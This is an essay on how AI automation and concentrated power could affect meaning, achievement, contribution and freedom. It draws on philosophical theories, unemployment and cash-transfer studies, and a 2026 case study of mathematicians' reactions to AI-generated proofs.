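Wolf's main test case is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined the gods taking pity on him and injecting him with something that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would give Sisyphus a good life. Wolf thinks it might make him worse off, because he would either be deluded about the stone or have lost the intelligence to notice that the work was pointless. Rulers with highly capable AI could probably keep people absorbed in something equally futile, and in Wolf's view the people's contentment would not make their lives meaningful.

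The difficulty with this view is that somebody has to judge what is worthwhile. Wolf accepts that such judgements must be somewhat objective, and admits that people are uncomfortable making them about other people's lives. That discomfort seems healthy, since a government could use the theory to dismiss any way of life it disliked.

On Wolf's account, people need little from the economy to find meaning. She thinks the size of what they serve is irrelevant, though people often say that a good life serves something larger than oneself. Caring for a disabled partner is enough, and so is devotion to philosophy or basketball. None of these has to earn money, and a person doesn't have to be better at them than a machine.

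### Achieving something

Achievement is harder to protect from automation. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) opens with Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go who lost 4–1 to an AI in 2016. He retired three years later, saying he would not be at the top even if he became the number one player.

Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how much it was due to the person rather than luck, how much effort or time it took, and how freely the person chose to pursue it. A lottery winner scores poorly on the second and third criteria, however large the prize.

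Workers can lose the chance to achieve something even if they keep their jobs. Engineers who design a car for robots to build still have a large part in the result. A mechanic who repairs the robots does necessary work but has a smaller part in the result, like a band's road crew. Workers who assemble a car that an AI designed are following orders, as warehouse staff already do when an algorithm chooses their route. Danaher and Nyholm expect the supervisory jobs to go mainly to an elite few, and even supervisors may achieve less. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go, found moves that its own programmers hadn't expected, so they could hardly take credit for those moves.

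*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) distinguishes two claims about automation: that it might remove some chances for achievement, and that it might leave people with fewer chances overall. The first is easy to accept, but the second depends on what people do instead. A warehouse worker who no longer has to walk a route set by an algorithm may not have lost much opportunity for achievement.

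Danaher and Nyholm also say that arbitrary effort adds nothing to an achievement. If an AI can write a perfectly good contract in a second, a lawyer who spends a week writing the same contract by hand has only made the job harder. But a marathon is still an achievement even though a car could cover the distance in half an hour, because the point is for a person to run it. AI is therefore a greater threat to achievements that consist of making something other people want than to sport, games and personal challenges. Lee's retirement is an awkward case, since Go is a game, but he had been aiming to be the best at it, which most players could never have hoped to be.

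### Having something to contribute

The philosopher Paul Gomberg sees contribution as a matter of fairness. In *How to Make Opportunity Equal* (2007), he proposes judging a society by what its members get to contribute, whereas most theories of justice focus on what they receive. He calls this contributive justice. Sayer develops the idea in *Contributive justice and meaningful work*, arguing that what people do shapes who they become at least as much as what they get. Complex work develops people's abilities and earns them recognition, while routine work can dull those abilities.

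Equal opportunity does not solve this problem. If a hospital has ten interesting jobs and ninety dull ones, even perfectly fair exams will leave ninety people with dull work. Gomberg proposes sharing both kinds, so that everyone does some of the routine work and gets a chance at the complex work. Sayer also cites Murphy's earlier argument that a process can be split into specialised tasks without limiting each person to one of them, because staff can rotate.

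The usual objection to Gomberg's theory is that surgeons train for many years, and a hospital that made them mop floors would waste much of that training. AI weakens this objection, because a society whose machines produced plenty could run some of its work inefficiently and still have enough. But AI also reduces the amount of complex work that needs a person. A government rich enough to give everyone more money still couldn't give everyone a task that other people would miss, and people would probably notice if it invented tasks to keep them busy. Gomberg's theory is therefore the hardest of the theories here for an automated society to satisfy.

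### The unemployed town

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda explored this question by studying people who had lost their jobs. The textile factory at Marienthal, a small town near Vienna, closed during the Depression. A team under Paul Lazarsfeld worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, when unemployment affected about three-quarters of the families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. Jahoda wrote most of the resulting book. The team gathered records on 478 families, the life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80 and lists of the meals that 40 families ate, according to the history blog Migrant Knowledge (2020).

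Marcus, in *Austria*, recounts that Otto Bauer, the leader of the Social Democrats, suggested studying Marienthal to settle a debate about whether long unemployment makes people apathetic or revolutionary. In Marienthal it mostly made them apathetic, and they lost interest in politics too. The psychologist Oeser reports that the team classed 23% of families as unbroken, 69% as resigned and 8% as broken, meaning that they had stopped looking after their children or keeping up appearances. Of 100 men, 88 carried no watch, and people came late even to meals. They had far more free time than before, yet very few read books or newspapers.

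The unemployed may not defend their own interests. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people revolt when they would gain by it, but most of Marienthal's unemployed families had stopped making plans of any kind.

However, the families had lost their wages as well as their work, and poverty harmed their health, so the study can't show how much of the apathy came from being idle and how much from being poor.

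Jahoda later listed what a job provides besides pay. In Lehner's (2023) version, the list is a collective purpose, contact with other people, status, regular activity and a structure for the day. Lehner adds that a job provides these only if the pay and conditions are decent.

Some ninety years later, a job guarantee in the same town offered work to anyone who had been unemployed for a long time. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned participants to start earlier or later and compared the two groups. They report in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2022) that people in the programme gained on nearly everything Jahoda had listed, including time structure, recognition and collective purpose, though their physical health did not change. The University of Oxford's *How job guarantee programmes can eliminate long-term unemployment* quotes one participant: "Lacking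 work, you can't think positively – with work, you can." Joining was voluntary, and those who declined kept their benefits. But participants' incomes also rose, so this experiment does not separate the effects of work from those of money either.

### Work compared with cash

A trial among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh does separate them. The refugees could not legally take formal jobs or easily leave the camps, so many had little to do. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 of them to three groups.

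| Group | Weekly payment | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 taka (about $0.60) | Answered surveys |
| Cash | 450 taka (about $5.30) | Answered surveys |
| Work | About 450 taka, at 150 taka a day | Answered surveys and worked about three days a week |

The job was to record neighbours' activities four times a day, which the refugees were told would help aid organisations improve their services. Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the trial, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, reports that after about three months the work group scored 0.21 units higher than the control group on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three other measures. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual for such an index, that is a modest but useful gain. Hussam and colleagues found that cash alone did not raise the index, even though it was worth more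 than twice people's initial savings. Given the choice, 66% of the workers were willing to give up cash payments and keep working for nothing.

This is the best evidence here that work can benefit people apart from the money. It does not show which part of the work helped, because the job gave people an occupation, a schedule, a role and a cause together. The workers were willing to work unpaid, which suggests that the wage was not the main benefit, so a volunteer might have gained about as much. People who have more to do than refugees in a camp would probably gain less.

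In a much larger cash experiment in Texas and Illinois, the research organisation OpenResearch studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes. It randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that people who received it worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

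Recipients reported greater well-being than the control group in the first year, but not in the second. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress and mental health.

We can learn little from the trial about life without a job, because most recipients kept working. They also knew that the money would stop after three years, which is a good reason not to give up a career for painting or local politics. We therefore can't conclude that people don't know what to do with freedom. But the trial does suggest that a basic income alone would not make people more satisfied in the long run, even people who could clearly use the money.

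### Why retirement helps the unemployed

German survey data suggest that some of the harm of unemployment comes from other people's expectations. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, tracked people's yearly ratings of their life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, as they moved from working life into retirement between 1984 and 2009. Retirement hardly changed the routine of the 696 who had been unemployed for a long time, since they had no job before or after it. Their average income rose by only about 6%.

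| | Last year before retirement | First year of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Employed people | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Long-term unemployed people | 6.12 | 6.47 |

Retirement closed about a third of the gap between the two groups. Hetschko and his co-authors explain this by social norms. People expect a healthy 58-year-old to have a job but don't expect a pensioner to, so an unemployed person who retires no longer violates the norm. The rest of the gap is not necessarily a lasting effect of unemployment, since the unemployed group also had worse health and less education. VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* reports that retirement returned people to the satisfaction they had before their last spell of unemployment, and attributes most of the long-term psychological harm to lost identity.

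Retirement also ends the pressure to look for work, which could be a relief in itself. The researchers controlled for whether people had recently looked for work, but that would not capture the worry of someone who had stopped looking and still dreaded letters from the job centre.

Other research that Hetschko and colleagues review supports the explanation. In Britain, the gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people is smaller where local unemployment is higher. In Switzerland, the gap is smaller where voters showed a weaker work ethic in a referendum on unemployment benefits. Long-term unemployed Germans feel about as good over the course of a day as people with jobs, because they replace work with things they enjoy more, but they are less satisfied when they assess their lives as a whole.

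The retirement effect and the benefit of work in the refugee camps were both larger for men than for women. This fits the explanation if people expect men in particular to earn a living. Marienthal is harder to explain this way. When most of the families in a town have lost their work, being unemployed should carry less shame, yet resignation was still the usual response. Poverty may account for that, or expectations built up over a working lifetime may not disappear within two years of a factory closing.

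### Jobs in the oil states

The richest Gulf states have distributed a lot of their oil money to citizens as jobs. The state employs most Kuwaitis and Qataris who work, usually with good pay and little risk of dismissal. Oil pays for much of what these citizens have, but they are not living without work, so their experience can't show what would happen if work disappeared.

Public employment in the Gulf could help separate the value of being employed from the value of being needed. An official whose ministry would run equally well without him has an income, colleagues, office hours and a title. He has nearly everything on Jahoda's list of what employment provides, except a reason to think the work matters. Researchers could compare such officials with similar citizens in jobs the country depends on, such as teaching or medicine. Comparing Gulf citizens with Europeans would be less useful,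 because their religion, family life and politics also differ.

### Having a say

People might also want a part in decisions for its own sake. The economists Frey and Stutzer use the term "procedural utility" for the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made rather than from its result. Switzerland is a good place to look for it because its 26 cantons give citizens very different powers to propose laws, block laws or stop public spending by popular vote.

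Citizens of a canton with stronger rights might be more satisfied simply because its government is better. To separate this effect from that of having a say, *Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) compares citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal government but cannot vote. It uses more than 6,000 interviews from 1992 to 1994, in which people rated their satisfaction with life out of 10. Citizens were 0.55 points more satisfied than foreigners where rights were weak and 0.80 points more satisfied where rights were strong. The 0.25-point increase is the estimated value of having more of a say.

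Of the Swiss cantons Frey and Stutzer studied, Geneva gave citizens the weakest rights to take part in politics and Basel-Landschaft the strongest. After allowing for income, health and other differences, they estimated that moving from Geneva to Basel-Landschaft would make a citizen about nine percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied with life, from the political process itself, apart from its results. Moving from the lowest income group to the highest raised the likelihood by 6.5 points. Whether people actually voted made no measurable difference, so they seemed to value being able to take part, even if they seldom did.

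Later studies cast doubt on this. People speak French in Geneva and German in Basel-Landschaft, so a difference between them might reflect culture. Frey and Stutzer had allowed for language, but *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) did so with newer data and found no robust link between direct democracy and satisfaction, and none within any language group. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2012) also found very little evidence of a link. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the effect disappears once the analysis includes how satisfied people are with democracy, and that politics is secondary in most people's lives.

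That last test may be too strict. If political rights make people happier by making them more satisfied with their democracy, controlling for that satisfaction also removes the effect. The language result is harder to rebut, and it makes the original finding doubtful.

Even if the sceptics are right, they have shown only that people who can already vote gain little from voting on more things. Citizens of Geneva could still help remove their government. Foreigners in Switzerland could not, but they had courts to protect them and could usually vote in another country. Nobody in these studies lived under rulers who could not be removed, so the results can't show how much people would miss having a say if they lost it altogether.

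### What would remain without paid work

Paid work now supplies most of what is on Jahoda's list, but other activities could supply nearly all of it.

| What a job provides | Where else people could get it | Do other people have to need them? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | State payments, shares in companies | No |
| Time structure | Classes, team practice, worship | No |
| Regular activity | Sport, gardening, study | No |
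| Social contact | Family, friends, clubs | Not usually |
| Status | Whatever their neighbours admire | Often |
| Collective purpose | Care, volunteering, campaigning | Usually |

Of the benefits of a job, only income depends on pay by definition, and a government could replace it. The others need organisation. In Marienthal, unemployed people had the time to study or run clubs and mostly didn't, so an automated society would be unwise to assume that people who lose their jobs will start choirs or football leagues on their own.

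Being needed is harder to replace. It matters most to Gomberg's account and to achievements that consist of making something useful. Close relationships would probably still meet some of this need, because people want their own parents and friends, however capable the machines are. But fewer people could feel that strangers relied on them, as a bus driver or an electrician can today. AI has now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so mathematicians may be among the first to find out how much that matters.

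The direct evidence that having a say makes people more satisfied is weak. But having a say also protects other sources of meaning. Wolf's account requires people to act on what they care about, and Danaher and Nyholm give people more credit for what they choose freely. Someone who devotes her life to a newspaper, a church or a nature reserve can't act on what she cares about or choose freely to continue if the government closes it and she has no way to object.

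All these findings come from places where adults expected to work or, in the camps, wished they could. The German results suggest that unemployment would hurt less if nobody expected anyone to have a job. That is hopeful, but retirement is a poor model for a whole life without a job. Pensioners can look back on decades of work, and other people tend to think they have earned their rest, neither of which would be true of a 20-year-old who had never had a job and never would.

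The first generation without jobs would probably struggle most, because they would have trained for careers that no longer existed. Their grandchildren might find living without a job as normal as aristocrats once did. But aristocrats had estates to run, regiments to command and seats in parliament, and a public with no power would have none of these.

Surveys may not settle whether those grandchildren were living well. Most of these studies measured satisfaction, mood or mental health, and Taylor's contented Sisyphus would score very well on those measures. To distinguish his life from a good one, researchers would also have to ask what people spent their days doing, whether anyone else valued it, and whether they had been free to choose something else.

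## What has happened in mathematics, where a few companies' AI overtook the experts?

Research mathematicians had work that fit most theories of what makes a life meaningful. They chose their own problems, cared about them for years and knew exactly what they had contributed. In 2026, AI belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic began solving the hardest of those problems before mathematicians could. Universities still pay their mathematicians, so mathematics is an early example of people losing their calling while they still have an income.

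### The proofs of autumn 2026

Earlier in the year, OpenAI's models had solved ten open problems, including one in Ramsey theory. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had not necessarily expected to see that one solved in his lifetime. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports him saying that nearly all the most celebrated AI results were counterexamples, which show that a conjecture is false. He added that the models could also prove difficult statements, and results that autumn supported this.

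On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. On 6 October, it released hundreds of AI-generated results at once. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

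In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in about six weeks. A month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost 600 days to finish. Members of the Lean community confirmed that the code was correct before anyone understood the argument, and mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a version that people could follow. At almost the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem alone for nearly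 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript.

### What young mathematicians said

Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to write to their department about AI, so they surveyed their classmates. The survey spread to nearly 60 institutions. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). The table combines figures from *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) and *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital).

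| Subject of the question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Getting a job that can become permanent | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

The 70% figure comes from a question about whether the probability of staying had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". DeepTech reports the answers as a falling wish to stay, but a student who loved mathematics as much as ever could have said the probability had gone down because she expected universities to hire fewer people. One respondent compared the $40,000 a year that a postdoc costs with $2,000 of AI for a professor. The answers about motivation are better evidence of lost purpose, and they were slightly more negative. Even so, although 81% had considered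 changing their plans because of AI, fewer than one in ten had decided to.

Most respondents said they had chosen mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty. Solving problems came third. Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could move to "proof digestion", turning the machines' proofs into something humans can follow and teach. More than half of the respondents said they would leave if this were all that remained, even though it seems suited to people who mainly want to understand.

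One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank holds and you can walk across, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you won't know why the bridge has to be there. Others doubted that anyone would pay thousands of young people to explain machines' work, and expected AI to take over the explaining as well. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) similarly warns that anyone who hopes AI can't pose problems, write exposition or build theories will be disappointed.

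The survey is weak evidence of how many mathematicians feel this way, because people chose whether to answer and most were in the United States. If only half of all young mathematicians thought their chances had fallen, but they were a little over twice as likely to respond as the others, the result would still have been 70%.

Other things besides AI might also have discouraged them, and the survey question behind the 70% didn't mention AI. Powell (2026) reports in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* that fewer young researchers in America plan academic careers amid changes in policy on funding and international students. But those changes can't easily explain why so many disliked using AI or expected to lose jobs to it. Almost everyone also answered that survey before 6 October, so it largely missed the effect of OpenAI's mass release and entirely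 missed that of the Riemann proof.

### Credit and understanding

Some mathematicians had expected problems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) was published on 2 June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, and thousands of people have signed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and says that credit and responsibility for a result belong only to humans. One reason it gives is that models learn from published papers and often fail to cite the people whose ideas they combine.

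The companies have not followed this rule. OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Anthropic's practice has some merit, since putting a person's name on a proof they didn't find would also mislead readers. But credit does nothing for Claude, while a young mathematician needs it to get a job.

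The best-known protest came three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when 25 Fields medallists published a joint declaration. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. The declaration, given in full in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to guide mathematicians to new ideas. Whoever solved one had almost certainly found a new idea, which others then spent years simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. When an AI delivers only the solution, the problem can no longer serve as a guide, and nobody has learned the idea behind the solution. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before the declaration.

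Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that the field is in crisis but argues that mathematicians differ in temperament. Some solve problems as a way to understand mathematics, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems. He discloses that OpenAI gives him free early access to models but has never paid him. He has also lost something himself, because his group at Cambridge was trying to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models now prove theorems without those insights. If he is right about temperament, the medallists have understated the loss, because mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems can't take comfort in the idea that understanding was the real goal.

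Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher writing for himself, gave a formal answer to the declaration, and neither company gave a comparable one. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, including a classification whose proof takes up thousands of pages. He also compares their skill to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done by satellite receivers, a change nobody regrets. The comparison works for people who use mathematics to get something else done, as a ship's captain used longitude to find the ship's position, but many mathematicians wanted to work out the answers themselves.

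The second response, by the postdoc M. Levent Doğan, blames the profession. Universities spent decades counting papers and rewarding whoever proved a theorem first, so they shouldn't be surprised that a machine built to produce theorems outperforms everyone. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, makes a similar complaint and quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who thought that explaining mathematics was work for second-rate minds. Mathematicians can address this part of the problem themselves. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes hiring people for their talks, discussion and mentoring as well as their papers. That would help a good teacher keep her job, but it wouldn't give her back the experience of proving something first.

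### If every mathematician had the same model

In 2026, AI became able to do mathematicians' work, and a few companies decided which problems it worked on, who could use the strongest models, and when to release the results.

The Leiden Declaration explains that AI companies chose mathematics partly because a computer can check a formal proof without human help. Developers can therefore generate and mark an unlimited supply of training problems, which they hope will make their models better at reasoning in general. Famous conjectures also make good publicity. Mathematicians have a recognised place in universities and public policy, but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that now affects their field. Jim Portegies, who convened the declaration's working group, told Scientific American that people working on AI proofs often "retreat behind closed doors" because of the commercial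 interest.

OpenAI did ask for advice. A group whose members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, one of the 25 medallists, has advised it on coordinating the release of results from an internal model. The group is hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI still owns the model and can ignore the group's advice.

We can separate the two causes by imagining that every mathematician could use the companies' best internal models, with as much computing power as the companies' own staff have.

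| Complaint | With equal access |
|---|---|
| AI solves a problem before the person working on it | Remains, and might happen more often |
| Nobody understands the proof | Remains |
| A university would rather pay for AI than for a postdoc | Remains |
| Young researchers pay for AI they dislike | They stop paying but still have to use it |
| Company staff have stronger models than anyone else | Disappears |
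| One company decides when hundreds of results appear | Mostly disappears, though results might still come in a flood |
| Companies pick the problems | Mostly disappears |

Most of what the young mathematicians complained about would remain even if everyone had a better model. One group told a visitor about a problem they had spent months on, and everyone agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof. The visitor needed no special access to do that, and more visitors could do the same with better models. Some respondents have stopped talking about unfinished work or listing ideas for future research in their papers.

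How people with an AI advantage treat other researchers still makes a difference. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes how a researcher named Aluna used an OpenAI model and a supercomputer to overtake a team. The model produced a method that would have taken the team months to develop, and the computation then took 43 hours. Although Aluna's advantage was at least as large as the visitor's, he invited the team to write a joint paper, and they became co-authors.

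Mathematicians can't rely on everyone to be so considerate, because each of them has a reason to use AI whatever the others do. More than 60% of the survey's AI users pay for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind. Many might prefer that nobody used AI, but anyone who stopped alone would publish less and lose out on jobs. Free access would save mathematicians money, but it wouldn't make stopping easier.

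Equal access would therefore change less than it seems. If mathematicians wanted to keep some problems for students to learn on, they would have to agree among themselves and get the companies to agree too. A profession that controlled the models collectively could at least try this, but thousands of individuals with their own copies could not, because any one of them could break the agreement by solving the problems.

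The companies have so far helped mostly with money and access. According to DeepTech, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Simons Foundation, a large funder of mathematics, in a $15 million programme to fund workshops, check AI results and draw up standards. OpenAI also plans to give up to 200,000 researchers free access. One critic calculated that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and complained that much of it would go on checking the companies' own output.

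Jobs for human mathematicians depend on what funders think mathematics is for. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) thinks mathematics is a human practice, so it dies if people no longer get the chance to study it. If the only goal were to produce true statements, Aougab argues, a society should divide its mathematics budget among people, programs and planks of wood according to how many truths each can produce. Public funders could act on Aougab's view no matter who owned the models.

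### Why other scientists sound happier

Mathematicians' gloom is not typical of science. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one.

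A growing backlog has drawbacks, but it leaves people plenty to do. A biologist with ten new ideas still needs someone to grow the cells and run the experiments. In mathematics, the same model can suggest an idea and prove it, and Lean can check the proof on the same computer. Other sciences may keep people busy only as long as laboratories need them for physical work.

The two surveys also asked about different things, one about hours and hypotheses and the other about careers and motivation. A scientist could save seven hours a week while caring less about the work. Google sells AI, which is another reason for some caution. Career stage probably matters as well, because someone who already has a reputation and a permanent job can enjoy AI without worrying that it will replace them. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic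 tool" for him "at this stage in my career", and uses it to prove theorems, write software and proofread exams.

### From one profession to a whole society

Mathematicians are less typical of humanity than the medallists suggest when they describe their community as a miniature version of it, because few people are paid to think about whatever interests them most. Someone who cleans offices for the wage would lose less purpose to a machine than a mathematician does, but would miss the money more. Mathematicians also judge themselves by whether they did something first, so being overtaken hurts them in a way it might not hurt a nurse, whose patients need care whether or not a machine could give it better.

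The case is more informative about experts' influence over AI companies. Mathematicians are respected, well organised and quick to act, and they collected thousands of signatures within five days. They were consulted and given money and free subscriptions, but OpenAI still released its hundreds of results less than four weeks later. They had little to withhold, since the models had already learned from their published papers. Less prestigious professions would probably do no better against a company that no longer needed them.

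But the companies do not rule mathematicians. A student who gives up on research can still take another job, criticise OpenAI in public and vote for a party that promises to regulate it. The survey does not show how she would feel if she lost those options too.

It is also too early to tell whether the loss of motivation will last. The respondents had planned their lives around a career that changed within a few months. Students who begin a doctorate in 2027 will know what AI can do, and some may choose mathematics for the pleasure of understanding it, much as people learn the piano without expecting to play better than a recording. Asking these students the same questions would help separate the shock from any lasting harm, as long as someone also counts how many people no longer apply.

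## What would oligarchy take away that automation alone would not?

The mathematicians whom AI overtook in 2026 lost much of their motivation, but they kept their votes, their legal rights and the freedom to try something else. People usually imagine machines taking over work and a few people taking over power as happening together, but either could happen without the other. Comparing the four possible worlds helps show what oligarchy would add to a loss like theirs.

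In a working democracy, such as Denmark today, the economy needs people's labour and people can replace their government. The Soviet Union was a working autocracy, which needed its miners and engineers but gave them no real say in government. In an automated democracy, machines do nearly all the work, but voters still choose the government and decide how to divide the proceeds. In an automated oligarchy, machines do the work and nobody can remove the few people who control them. Only the two automated societies are hypothetical. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

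| What people could lose | Working democracy | Working autocracy | Automated democracy | Automated oligarchy | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Wages and benefits | Wages, because rulers need workers | Payments that voters can defend | Payments that rulers can stop | Both together |
| Useful work | Plentiful | Plentiful | Scarce outside close relationships | Scarce outside close relationships | Automation |
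| Achievement | Many fields | Many fields, some closed | Mostly games, art and personal challenges | The same, where rulers permit | Mostly automation |
| Political say | Yes | Very little | Yes | None | Concentration |
| Security from arbitrary power | Fairly good | Poor | Fairly good | None | Concentration |
| Chance to rise | Work, business, politics | Work, the ruling party | Politics, fame | Rulers' favour | Both together |
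| Variety in ways of life | Wide | Narrower | Possibly wider than now | Whatever rulers tolerate | Concentration |

Automation alone would cause most of the loss of useful work. If a robot can rewire a house, people no longer need an electrician, no matter who owns the robot. A democracy could reserve some roles for people on principle, as courts keep juries even when a panel of judges might be quicker, but it could hardly do this for most jobs. Automation also diminishes achievement that consists of making something other people want. Mathematicians have already felt that loss without an oligarchy, though rulers could make it worse by barring people from a field.

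Concentrated power threatens people's political say and their security with or without automation. Stalin's government badly needed engineers and still arrested many of them. The variety in how people live might increase under automation if power stayed shared, since people who don't need to live near an employer could join a monastery, farm by hand or spend ten years sailing. That variety would shrink if a few people used their own tastes to decide what everyone else could do.

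People could keep an income and a chance to rise under automation or oligarchy alone, but perhaps not under both. Nikita Khrushchev, a metalworker born to poor peasants, rose to lead the Soviet Union because the state needed huge numbers of managers and had to recruit them from below. In an automated democracy, someone who had never had a job could still win an election. An automated oligarchy would offer neither route, since its rulers would not need talent and voters could not promote anyone. Income would be at risk for the same reasons. Workers under an autocrat get paid because the work would otherwise stop, and jobless voters get paid because they could change the government. People with neither work nor a vote would have to rely on their rulers' goodwill for an income.

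Treating automation and oligarchy as independent is a simplification. A government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to answer to them, so democracy might be hard to keep once work is automated.

### Pettit's doorkeeper

The philosopher Philip Pettit has worked for decades on a theory of freedom that applies to people who live well only as long as someone else allows it. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares it with two older theories. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. He thought freedom requires every option to be open, including those a person doesn't want.

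Pettit adds that people are free only if no one can take away their options whenever they like. Even if someone with that power never uses it, others keep their options only because he lets them. Roman republicans made the same point about a slave with a kind master. Pettit applies it to workers whose employer can dismiss them at will, and to a wife whose husband has legal powers that she lacks. Even if the husband wishes he didn't have those powers, she still depends on his continued goodwill.

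Suppose a population lives comfortably on payments that its rulers can withdraw. On Hobbes's view, these people are free if they can do what they want, and on Berlin's, they are free as long as the rulers leave every option open. On Pettit's, they are unfree because the rulers have this power over them, even if they never use it. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test allows a lot of inequality, but nobody can have the power to ruin someone else on a whim. Because it concerns the reason for fear rather than fear itself, a person who refuses to be afraid of the rulers is still subject to domination, and a survey that found everyone relaxed would not show that they were free.

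The theory also explains why losing a job to a machine is a different kind of harm from domination. Pettit holds that only another agent's control makes a choice properly unfree. Natural obstacles matter because they limit what people can do, but a flood that destroys a farm does not dominate the farmer. Automation is like the flood until somebody can decide who loses their job. It can still make people easier to dominate, because Pettit thinks poverty and other disadvantages leave them exposed to whoever is stronger.

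Roman writers distinguished domination by the state (*imperium*) from domination by private people (*dominium*), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An automated oligarchy could combine them, with the same few people acting as government, landlord and only supplier.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that Pettit's ideal defeats itself. As Lovett and Pettit summarise his argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, individuals need a state to protect them, and the people must control that state or it will dominate them. But a people strong enough to control the state could also use that power against any one person. An automated democracy would have this problem, because a majority could vote to cut off a minority's income.

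Simpson is right that shared power does not remove the danger. But on Pettit's account, domination depends partly on how easily and safely someone could interfere. Seven rulers could cut off a village in an afternoon, while a majority would have to persuade millions of people, get past the courts and accept the risk of being in the minority next time.

### The same $3,000 as a gift and as a right

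Suppose that Ana receives the same $3,000 a month in two versions of her life. In one, a council of seven people pays her because it chooses to. In the other, a law entitles her to the money. An official who wants to stop the payments has to prove to an independent court that she doesn't qualify, and only an elected parliament can change the law.

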